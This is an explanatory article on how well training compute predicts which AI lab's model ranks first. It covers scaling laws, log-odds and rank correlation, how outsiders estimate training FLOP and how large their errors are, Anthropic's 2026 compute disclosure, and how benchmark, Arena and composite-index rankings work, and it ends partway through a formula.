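# How well training compute predicts which AI lab's model ranks highest

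## What is being compared: training compute and capability rankings

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform to train an AI model. A capability ranking orders models from best to worst, usually by their scores on standard tests. Researchers outside the AI companies compare the two because advances over the past decade came largely from bigger training runs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. Companies often leave the compute figure out of their papers, which makes the comparison harder. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems and estimates the missing figures where it can.

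Even if more compute makes better models, the company with the biggest training run may not have the best model, for reasons that are mostly arithmetic.

### Training compute

AI chips work on floating-point numbers, which are a computer's form of scientific notation, an integer of fixed length times a power of a fixed base. One operation on such numbers, such as a multiplication, is one FLOP. The European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's edition of *Article 3*, defines the term as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". A FLOP count measures an amount of work, but people also use "compute" for a chip's speed, in operations per second, and for the chips themselves, which causes much confusion. Training compute usually means the operations used in one model's final training run, excluding failed runs, experiments and the compute used to answer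 users.

The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its data was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5e26 FLOP (5 times 10 to the power 26). A machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need almost 16,000 years to do that many. Developers finish pre-training, the longest part of training, in weeks or months by running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips at once.

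Training compute also differs enormously between models, so nearly every chart of it uses a logarithmic scale. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) lists DeepMind's Gopher, a large language model for its time, at 5.76e23 FLOP. On an ordinary axis one metre long, with Grok 4 at the far end, Gopher would sit about a millimetre from zero, and every smaller model would fall within that millimetre. On a logarithmic axis, each equal step multiplies compute by ten, so the distance from 1e23 to 1e24 is the same as from 1e25 to 1e26. This suits training compute, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about fivefold a year at the frontier since 2020. It also makes some large differences look small. A lab may spend a great deal of money to use twice as much compute as a rival, but its model will appear less than a third of a step further along the axis.

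Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts text better. The usual estimate of the compute for this stage is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text. Post-training is everything after that. Developers may train the model further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training as using a lot of compute and post-training as using a moderate amount. It also finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Two models with identical pre-training can therefore differ considerably in capability.

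The expectation that capability follows compute predates most of the models compared here. In 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. Some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that how the compute is used also matters. They trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

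Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C the compute, L∞ a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α positive constants. Subtract the floor, put both axes on a logarithmic scale, and the curve becomes a straight line with slope −α. The exponent tends to be small. Kaplan and colleagues put it at about 0.05 for compute when model size and data are well chosen, in a version of the formula without a floor, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by some 11%.

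*From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, whose slope can change from one experimental setting to another. In the original experiments, Kaplan and colleagues varied scale within a single recipe, training all their models on the same collection of web text. Models from different companies differ in their data, methods and people as well as their compute. A scaling law therefore gives a lab good reason to expect that its own next model will improve with more compute, but much weaker reason to expect that it will beat another lab's.

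### Scores, log-odds and correlation

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Rankings may be based on one benchmark, on people's votes on which model's answer is better, or on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number.

Percentage scores are hard to relate directly to compute because they can't go below 0 or above 100. A model at 95% can gain at most five points, however much compute its developer adds. Scores therefore tend to form an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Statisticians straighten this curve by converting scores to log-odds. For a score y, written as a fraction, the log-odds are ln(y / (1 − y)), the natural logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong. A score of 50% becomes 0, and 90%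 becomes about 2.2. Going from 50% to 60% raises the log-odds by about as much as going from 90% to 93%. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses this transformation to relate scores to the logarithm of compute.

This example uses five invented models, each from a different lab, to show how the statistics work. The last column gives the score each model would have if it lay exactly on the straight line that best fits all five when log-odds are plotted against the logarithm of compute.

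| Invented model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Log-odds | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 1e23 | 20% | −1.39 | 21% |
| B | 2024 | 1e24 | 40% | −0.41 | 40% |
| C | 2026 | 1e26 | 88% | 1.99 | 82% |
| D | 2026 | 2e26 | 83% | 1.59 | 85% |
| E | 2026 | 4e26 | 86% | 1.82 | 89% |

Correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). The correlation here is 0.98, and the line rises by 0.94 in log-odds for every tenfold increase in compute.

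R² is the share of the variation in log-odds that the line accounts for. The models' squared distances from the average log-odds add up to 9.27, and their squared distances from the line add up to 0.35, so R² is 1 − 0.35/9.27, or 0.96. With a single predictor, this equals the correlation squared. The choice of scale matters a lot, since R² for the same five models drops to 0.52 when raw FLOP counts replace their logarithms.

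Rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, not on the sizes of the gaps between them. Each of the five models has one rank by compute and another by score, and the calculation uses the difference between the two. Model C is third by compute and first by score, a difference of 2. Models D and E each have a difference of 1, and A and B have the same rank on both. The squared differences add up to 6. For n models without ties, the rank correlation is usually calculated as 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. This is fairly high, but well below 0.98.

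### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Across the table's mix of large and small, old and new models, training compute predicts scores very well. The FLOP counts alone are enough to guess all five scores to within about six points, on a range from 20% to 88%. This correlation doesn't show how much of the difference compute causes, because labs with a lot of compute have other advantages that may account for some of it. For example, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers around twice as much as the Chinese lab DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

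Why the best score rises over the years is a separate question. The record in the table goes from 20% in 2023 to 40% in 2024 and 88% in 2026, while the compute behind it grows a thousandfold. Researchers also improved their methods during that time, so the rise could reflect both compute and methods. Suppose a sixth model, trained in 2026 with only model A's 1e23 FLOP, scores 45%. Better methods alone would then account for about a third of the climb from A to C, measured in log-odds, and the slope of 0.94 would overstate the effect of compute. The five original models cannot separate the two causes because the later ones all have more compute. That would take models trained with different amounts of compute in the same period, or with the same amount in different periods.

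Then there is the question of which lab is first at one date. In 2026 the contenders are C, D and E. The line puts E on top with 89%, D second and C last. In fact C wins, with a quarter of E's compute, and the rank correlation among the three is −0.5. (Three models are far too few for that number to mean much, but a ranking of leading labs never has many more.)

The same line does well on the whole table but badly at the top, where compute varies much less. From A to E, compute grows by a factor of 4,000, which raises the line by about 3.4 in log-odds. From C to E it grows by only a factor of 4, which raises the line by less than 0.6. Model C lies 0.5 above the line, perhaps because its lab had better data or a better post-training method. That advantage is small compared with 3.4, but because E lies a little below the line, it is enough to rank C above E. Statisticians call this weakening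 of a correlation within a narrow band range restriction.

Compute gets the order of the top three models badly wrong, but this barely lowers R². Reassigning the same three scores to follow compute exactly (83% to C, 86% to D and 88% to E) would raise R² only from 0.96 to just under 1. A high R² across all models is therefore almost no evidence about which model comes first.

Loose use of the word "frontier" blurs these distinctions. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short notice about the study by Mertens and colleagues, gives a share of performance "at the frontier" that scale alone explains. The study's calculation takes the best model from the sample's first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best from its last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and divides each model's score into parts due to compute and parts due to other things. It concerns why the best score rose and doesn't compare labs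 at the same date, though a reader could easily take the share for a statement about OpenAI against Google.

### Why the answer matters

A lot of money and some law depend on which of these questions compute can answer. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million for all of 2023. If compute determines which lab leads, a competitor without that much money has no realistic chance of first place; if compute only gets a lab into the leading group, one with better methods could still come first. Epoch AI asks whether labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute, including many Chinese companies, can make up the difference with better algorithms, imitation, or training on their rivals' outputs. (Its essay is mostly about a company's total compute,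 not the compute in one training run.) If a tenfold shortage is hard to overcome, export controls on chips can hold Chinese labs back, whether or not compute predicts the order of two American labs a factor of two apart. A legal threshold can rely on an even weaker relationship, because compute only has to roughly separate strong models from weak ones. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 1e25 FLOP, and a recital in *AI Act Documents* calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal paper on the site of the law firm Cravath, lists other measures lawmakers could have chosen, including benchmark results, revenue and number of users. The threshold still works if compute fails to predict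 the order of labs far above it. But a very capable model that needed only 5e24 FLOP would escape the presumption, and the Commission would have to evaluate or designate that model, or amend the threshold, to cover it.

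## How a model's training compute is estimated, and how large the errors are

Applying a legal threshold of 1e25 FLOP requires someone to count the operations used in training. The developer can do this because its engineers know which chips ran and for how long. Everyone else has to estimate the number from what the developer has revealed, such as a parameter count, the size of a cluster, or a remark about spending. If the developer has revealed nothing, outsiders estimate compute from how well the model performs, which is a problem if they then want to test whether compute predicts performance.

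### Counting parameters and tokens

The simplest method is the usual rule for pre-training, six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Two of the six operations are the multiplication and the addition that each parameter takes part in when the model predicts a token; the other four go into working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8e25 FLOP. Meta published the same figure in its own paper.

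N has to be the number of parameters active on each token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 10.2 trillion tokens, so Epoch AI estimates its compute at 1.3e24 FLOP. Using all 236 billion parameters would give 1.4e25, which is eleven times too high and would wrongly put the model over the European threshold.

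Token counts can be just as uncertain. The Chinese company 01.AI wrote that it "used approximately 3T tokens" for its model Yi-34B, and Epoch AI's staff had to decide whether that meant the size of the dataset or the amount of training, which can differ because a developer can go through a dataset more than once. DeepSeek-V2.5 merges two models that shared part of their training, so estimating its compute required working out which tokens to count only once. For GLM-4, the Chinese company Zhipu AI gave a token count of ten trillion but no parameter count. Epoch AI's annotator used a guess of 200 billion parameters from elsewhere on the web because it "seems plausible to me". The resulting estimate is 1.2e25 FLOP, give or take an order of magnitude (1.2e24 to 1.2e26).

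### Counting chips and hours

If a developer has told more about its hardware than about its model, the calculation starts there instead:

C ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform if it never had to wait. Utilization is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. In Epoch AI's worked examples it is between 30% and 43%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Peak speed also depends on the number format, and recent chips typically do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Guessing the wrong format can therefore, on its own, put an outsider's estimate off by a factor of about two.

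Both methods can be applied to Llama 3 70B, and their estimates differ. Meta trained the model's 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which implies 6.3e24 FLOP. Meta also reported using 6.4 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which peak at about 990 trillion operations per second. At peak speed throughout, the chips would have performed 2.3e25 FLOP. Epoch AI had to guess the actual utilization. Meta had reached 38% to 41% with its 405-billion-parameter model, and Epoch AI reasoned that a smaller model, which needs less traffic between machines, should reach at least 43%. Utilization of 43% gives 9.8e24 FLOP, 56% more than the first estimate. Epoch AI recorded the geometric mean of the two estimates, 7.9e24 FLOP.

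Averaging the two estimates is questionable, because the 6.3e24 comes entirely from numbers Meta published, while the 9.8e24 relies partly on a guess. The estimates would agree if utilization were 28%, or if some chip-hours were lost to restarts or spent on other work. Epoch AI itself uses 6.3e24 elsewhere, including in its entry for Hermes 2 Theta, which Nous Research made by further training Llama 3 70B. The dataset therefore lists less compute for Hermes 2 Theta than for the model it was built from. An error of 25% hardly matters on a chart that covers several orders of magnitude, but Meta was unusually open about this model, and the errors discussed next are larger.

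The two methods often agree more closely. For Llama 2 70B they give 7.7e23 and 8.4e23, and for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B they give 1.8e25 and 1.9e25. The Nemotron agreement is less reassuring, though, because the two estimates probably aren't independent. Nvidia published the number of chips and the utilization but not the length of the run. Epoch AI's staff calculated that from the time per batch, which was 8 seconds for 9.4 million tokens, or 89 days for all 9 trillion. Engineers usually calculate utilization by dividing a parameters-and-tokens count by what the chips could have done in the time. Multiplying the utilization by the chips and the time then just gives the original count, so comparing the two estimates would catch an arithmetic error but not much else.

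OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or the amount of data used to train it. Epoch AI estimated the chips and training time from public information and put the training compute at 2.1e25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2e24 to 4.4e25. The top of that interval is more than five times the bottom. Epoch AI notes in its database that this estimate rests on much less information than most others.

### Working back from money

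Chip-hours can be estimated from the cost of training. For example, Epoch AI used this method for Mistral Large, which Mistral AI released in February 2024. Based on a *Wall Street Journal* article, Epoch AI assumed that training cost just under 20 million euros. It took the price of an H100, €1.90 an hour at the cloud provider Scaleway, from a post by the entrepreneur Emad Mostaque. At that price, 20 million euros buys 10.5 million chip-hours, or 3.8e10 chip-seconds. Multiplying this by 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilization of 30% gives an estimated 1.1e25 FLOP.

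Almost all of these inputs are uncertain. The estimate falls below 1e25 if Mistral spent €17.5 million, and rises to 1.5e25 if the chips ran at 40% utilization. Mistral may also have negotiated a discount, or the reported sum may include more than the final run. The estimate of 1.1e25 is therefore too uncertain to show that the model's training compute exceeded 1e25.

Epoch AI had even less evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick in early 2025 that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note reproduced in Willison (2025). Epoch AI used remarks of this kind to derive a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP and recorded 3.4e25, close to the middle on a logarithmic scale.

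### Guessing from other models and from scores

Outsiders had no figures for chips, parameters or price for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so Epoch AI estimated its training compute by comparing it with related models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably taken 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP, much like GPT-4. Opus 4 is a larger model, so Anthropic almost certainly used more compute to train it, probably between 5e25 and 2e26 FLOP. It might also be comparable to the next generation of models at other labs, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, but Epoch AI's own figures for those two, 6.4e25 and 4.6e26, differ by a factor of seven, so the comparison narrows the estimate very little. Epoch AI recorded a value of 1.5e26, towards the top of the range, and marks it speculative.

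This chain of reasoning starts from a compute figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that is estimated from benchmark scores. Epoch AI collects the scores of models whose compute it knows and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. For a model with unknown compute, it uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the model's score. The estimate is the median across all available benchmarks. Because methods improve over time, Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

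Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the compute of some models and estimating it from their scores. It also ran the test with the whole Llama 3 family left out at once.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 0.7 |
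| Llama 3 8B (family left out) | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (family left out) | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (family left out) | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 |

On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is fairly accurate for a method that uses no information about the training run, and it may be the best available way to judge whether a model probably exceeds 1e25 FLOP. But all the test models have published compute, and models from a closed lab with unpublished methods could easily fall further from the curve.

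The method overestimates compute for labs with good data and clever training, and this bias is a bigger problem than the size of the error. It estimates compute from a model's scores, so it treats any gain from skill as a gain from compute. DeepSeek-V2 got its scores from very little compute, and the method's estimate was almost five times what it had used.

Estimating compute from benchmark scores can make compute look like a better predictor of rank than it is, as the five invented models in the previous section show. Model C ranked first with 88% on 1e26 FLOP, followed by E with four times as much compute and D with twice as much. Suppose an analyst didn't know how much compute these three models used and estimated it from their scores using the fitted line. The estimates would be 3.4e26 FLOP for C, 2.2e26 for E and 1.3e26 for D. The order by compute would then match the order by score,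 and the rank correlation among the three would rise from −0.5 to 1. The analyst would find that compute decides which lab comes first, but only because the compute estimates came from the scores. Using different benchmarks for the estimate and the ranking helps only a little, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

At least one of the datasets contains compute estimates based on benchmark scores. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 1e25 FLOP has 33 entries, 25 of them with a compute estimate. Eleven of those estimates are for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The estimates for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and apparently GPT-4.5 come from benchmark scores, as does part of the estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Those for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 rely on the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only the estimates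 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet don't depend on benchmark scores. Correlating this list with a leaderboard to see how compute relates to rank among the three labs would therefore mostly mean comparing one set of scores with another. The GPT-4.5 estimate needs particular care because Mertens and colleagues use that model as the end point when they calculate why the best score rose.

Other models also got onto the list partly because of their scores. The start-up Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 took 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4e24 FLOP. Epoch AI raised this to 1.0e25 because the model beat its predecessor, Inflection-2, for which the company had reported that amount. Epoch AI also looked for large models from lesser-known developers by searching the leaderboards for scores as good as those of models known to be above the threshold. This search could miss a disappointing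 model trained with 2e25 FLOP if its developer kept quiet about it, and such models would weaken the correlation if they were included.

Epoch AI's chart of compute against GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, avoids this circularity. The data behind it include no compute figures for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro. Omitting these figures is the right decision, but it leaves GPT-4 as the only closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that has one. The data can therefore be used to study the general trend, but they provide almost no information about which lab's model ranks highest.

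Epoch AI has also declined to use the method where it expected a bias. It gives no figure for reasoning models such as o1, because compute and score may be related differently for them. Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro later than the models on the curve, and Epoch AI expected that improvements in methods since then would make the model's compute look larger than it was. It therefore recorded only that the model was likely above 1e25 FLOP.

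### What the confidence labels mean

Epoch AI labels nine of the list's 33 entries high-precision, fourteen low-precision and ten speculative. Most of the high-precision entries are models whose developers published either the training compute or the parameter and token counts. The low-precision entries include the estimates based on a reconstruction of GPT-4's hardware, on Mistral's reported cost and on benchmark scores. The speculative entries are based on comparisons with other models, and eight of the ten have no numerical estimate, only a judgement that the model probably exceeds 1e25 FLOP.

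None of the nine high-precision entries comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Four are from Meta, Nvidia and Inflection, three are from Chinese developers, and two are xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3. Epoch AI based its estimates for the two Grok models on training time, available hardware and statements by xAI and Elon Musk.

The labels describe the type of evidence better than they describe the likely error. The list gives an early version of GLM-4 as 1.2e25 FLOP and labels it high-precision because the figure comes from parameters and tokens. The notes to the GPQA data give the same figure for a version a few months newer, but they describe the parameter count as a guess and label the result "Likely", meaning within an order of magnitude either way. A researcher who kept only the high-precision entries would keep the GLM-4 estimate, which rests on a guess, along with Meta's published figure.

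How much these errors matter depends on how far apart the labs are in compute. If two labs' actual training compute differs by a factor of two, and each estimate is as uncertain as the one for GPT-4, the estimates will put the labs in the wrong order about one time in six, assuming independent errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If both estimates are only good to within an order of magnitude (again as a 90% interval), that rises to more than one time in three. For labs a factor of a hundred apart, the order will nearly always be right at either level of uncertainty. Errors of this size also weaken any correlation computed among the leading labs.

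### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

The developers that publish the most about their training compute are mainly those that let anyone download their models, and those models do not rank highest in 2026. The leading labs withhold their figures for competitive reasons, though Anthropic made a partial exception on 4 December 2026.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's history of pre-training loss and suggested that labs use loss to set common limits on their progress. Two weeks later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that loss is a good research tool but leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. The same day, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, posted on X that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind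 the company's models. McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 1e26 FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that many had taken considerably less.

News reports mixed up the two texts. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), credits the figure for 2026 models, which describes past training runs, to McCandlish. It credits Kaplan's article with a forecast that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 1e26 FLOP, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) instead attributes the 2026 figure to Kaplan.

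*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish confirmed on X that the figure counts post-training and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. The figure doesn't cover the three unreleased models on Kaplan's charts, or all the compute Anthropic uses to develop a model. In 机器之心's account, Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments and synthetic data use a great deal of it, and argues only that the total for a single run is no longer a good measure of capability. Whether a model's total should include the compute of a larger model that helped to teach it is a separate question.

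McCandlish said "most", and Anthropic released many models in 2026, including small ones like Claude Haiku 5.5, so a few others could have used far more than 1e26 FLOP. The clause about pushing the frontier is more informative, because it means that at least some models that advanced the state of the art used less than a fifth of the 5e26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. McCandlish didn't name those models, so the statement gives only an upper limit for an unlisted group and can't be used to plot any individual model.

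No outsider has checked Anthropic's figure, and the company has something to gain from looking efficient. But it also uses the figure to argue for stricter rules on itself. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models by a threshold of 1e26 FLOP, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering such thresholds to 1e25 for large developers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, but admits that it can't see their data. Without that data, even people inside a leading lab have to guess how their compute compares with that of other labs.

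### Outside estimates for the models of 2026

Before the disclosure, guesses about the training compute of Anthropic's largest model were much higher. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated that Anthropic had trained Claude Mythos with around 1e27 FLOP. *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, which quotes his guess, notes that Epoch AI's long-run trend also predicts roughly 1e27 FLOP.

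Neither basis has much to do with Mythos itself. Greenblatt reasoned from Anthropic's overall supply of compute, which the company also needs for experiments and for serving its users. Correlating such estimates with a leaderboard would test whether a lab's total compute predicts rank, rather than whether a model's training compute does. The trend is even less useful for comparing labs, since it gives every leading lab the same number at the same date.

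Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates on LessWrong, noted in backslashN's thread that Anthropic's statement is consistent with Mythos and the related Fable models exceeding 1e26 FLOP, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 as well. Several earlier versions of Opus would then fall below 1e26. Nesov supposes 3e26 FLOP for Fable 5. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 have the same pre-training loss (0.250) in the figures that 机器之心 reproduces, which suggests that they may share a pre-trained base. If they do, Nesov's supposition and Greenblatt's guess concern the same pre-training run and differ by more than a factor of three. Anthropic's statement is compatible with both.

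Nesov's revised estimate for the Opus 4 models shows how a careful outside estimate can go wrong. Nesov first inferred the model's size from its price and a plausible profit margin, arriving at about 650 billion active parameters. At 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens in total, the formula 6 × N × D gives 3.0e26 FLOP. After McCandlish's post, Nesov assumed that Anthropic's chips run less efficiently when serving users, so the same price implied a smaller model of about 450 billion active parameters. Nesov also halved the tokens per parameter to 60. With both changes, the formula gives 7.3e25 FLOP, about a quarter of the original estimate.

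Each of those assumptions changed by a factor of two or less, and the new values look at least as reasonable as the old ones. But compute depends on the model's size both directly and through the number of tokens, so cutting the size by 31% halves the estimate, and halving the tokens per parameter halves it again. If Anthropic had said nothing, Nesov would have had no reason to prefer either set of assumptions.

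The disclosure also suggests that Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 may be too high, although it doesn't cover that model, which dates from 2025. If Anthropic trained better models in 2026 with less than 1e26 FLOP, the lower half of Epoch AI's range, from 5e25 to 1e26, looks more likely than the recorded value. This isn't proof, because better methods could have let Anthropic use less compute for later models. Nesov has cut the forecast for Anthropic's next big pre-training run from 6e27 FLOP to about 1.5e27. The company has put off that run until January 2027.

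## How models are ranked: benchmarks, Arena votes and composite indices

Capability rankings are much easier to find than compute figures, because anyone with access to a model can test it. But there are many ways to rank models from test results, and they often put different models first. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on some well-known rankings and behind it on others. Whether compute predicts first place therefore depends partly on which ranking is used.

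### Single benchmarks

The simplest ranking sorts models by their percentage score on one benchmark. This stops working when the best models score close to 100%. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (very difficult maths problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (a test of hacking ability).

The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be lower than 100%, because benchmarks contain mistakes. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers, so Epoch AI treats 57% as the maximum score and rescales results to match. It similarly adjusts the bottom of the scale for multiple-choice tests, where random guessing earns some marks.

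Scores also depend on the test setup. To play ARC-AGI-3, a model needs software, called a harness, that shows it each puzzle and carries out its moves. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the foundation that runs the benchmark recorded 62.7% for Astra with its standard harness and 99.9% with another setup, called a Provider Adapter. OpenAI used the higher figure in its announcement. The two scores differ by 37 points, so comparing labs on this benchmark makes little sense unless they all used the same setup.

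A few lucky answers can also change the order of the leading models on GPQA Diamond, the science test from the previous section, because it has fewer than 200 questions. In Epoch AI's own runs, xAI's Grok 4 scored 87.0%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5 84.5%, with standard errors of 2.0 to 2.6 points. If the errors are independent, the 2.5-point difference between Grok 4 and GPT-5 has a standard error of about 3 points.

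Epoch AI used these runs to check whether developers inflate their scores. It compared the published GPQA scores of eight models, each from a different developer, with its own results. Six of the published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, by 0.4 to 2.8 points, but none of the eight differed significantly. This is good evidence against large exaggerations, at least on this benchmark. However, the check could not have detected discrepancies smaller than roughly 4 to 6 points, and the three leading labs were within 2.5 points of one another.

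### Arena votes

An Arena rating depends on what people prefer rather than on a marking scheme. A visitor to the Arena website, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then has to turn a huge number of these votes into one number per model. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. On the Arena's scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

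P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. The fitting procedure picks the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every model would change nothing.

Suppose A has a rating of 1,500 and B has 1,450. The exponent is −50/400, or −0.125, and 10 to that power is 0.75. A 50-point lead therefore gives A a probability of 1/1.75, or 57%, of winning a vote, an advantage that a casual user might not notice. If B is also 50 points ahead of a third model, C, the formula predicts that A will beat C 64% of the time, even if no visitor has ever compared those two. The Arena can therefore rank hundreds of models without pairing each with every other.

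Small leads take many votes to establish. If A and B were compared only with each other, it would take around 200 votes to clearly distinguish a 57% share from an even split. A 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of votes, and distinguishing that from an even split would take over 4,500.

Voters tend to like long answers with headings, lists and bold text, and collecting more votes doesn't correct for this. A developer can therefore raise a model's rating without making it more capable, by training it to write that way. In 2024 the Arena's operator introduced a correction called style control, which adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry calculation to estimate their effect on votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose under this correction and GPT-4o mini fell. Teaching a model a popular style takes very little compute compared with pre-training, so there is reason to expect compute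 to predict Arena ratings less well than it predicts scores on hard tests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a more serious criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that a few large companies had privately tested many unreleased variants and published only the best result. Meta alone tested 27 before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received less than 30% between them. That matters because the data are useful for training. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on a related test.

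The operator disputed some of the paper's figures. It also said that any developer could submit models before release, and that the system was not unfair to companies that chose to submit fewer.

This reply doesn't address the statistical problem. If a company tests 27 equally good variants and each rating has a standard error of 5 points, the luckiest will score about 10 points too high on average. New votes after release will remove that error, but a company that tests many variants is still more likely to find one that voters really do prefer. Meta's best variant, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, reached second place, but the version Meta released for download ranked about thirty places lower.

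### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Tests that suited the models of 2023 are now too easy, and nearly every 2023 model would have scored zero on a benchmark hard enough for the models of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale so that researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a project by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that Google DeepMind paid for. Its dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations.

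The ECI is similar in spirit to an Arena rating, except that the models' opponents are benchmarks. Its formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

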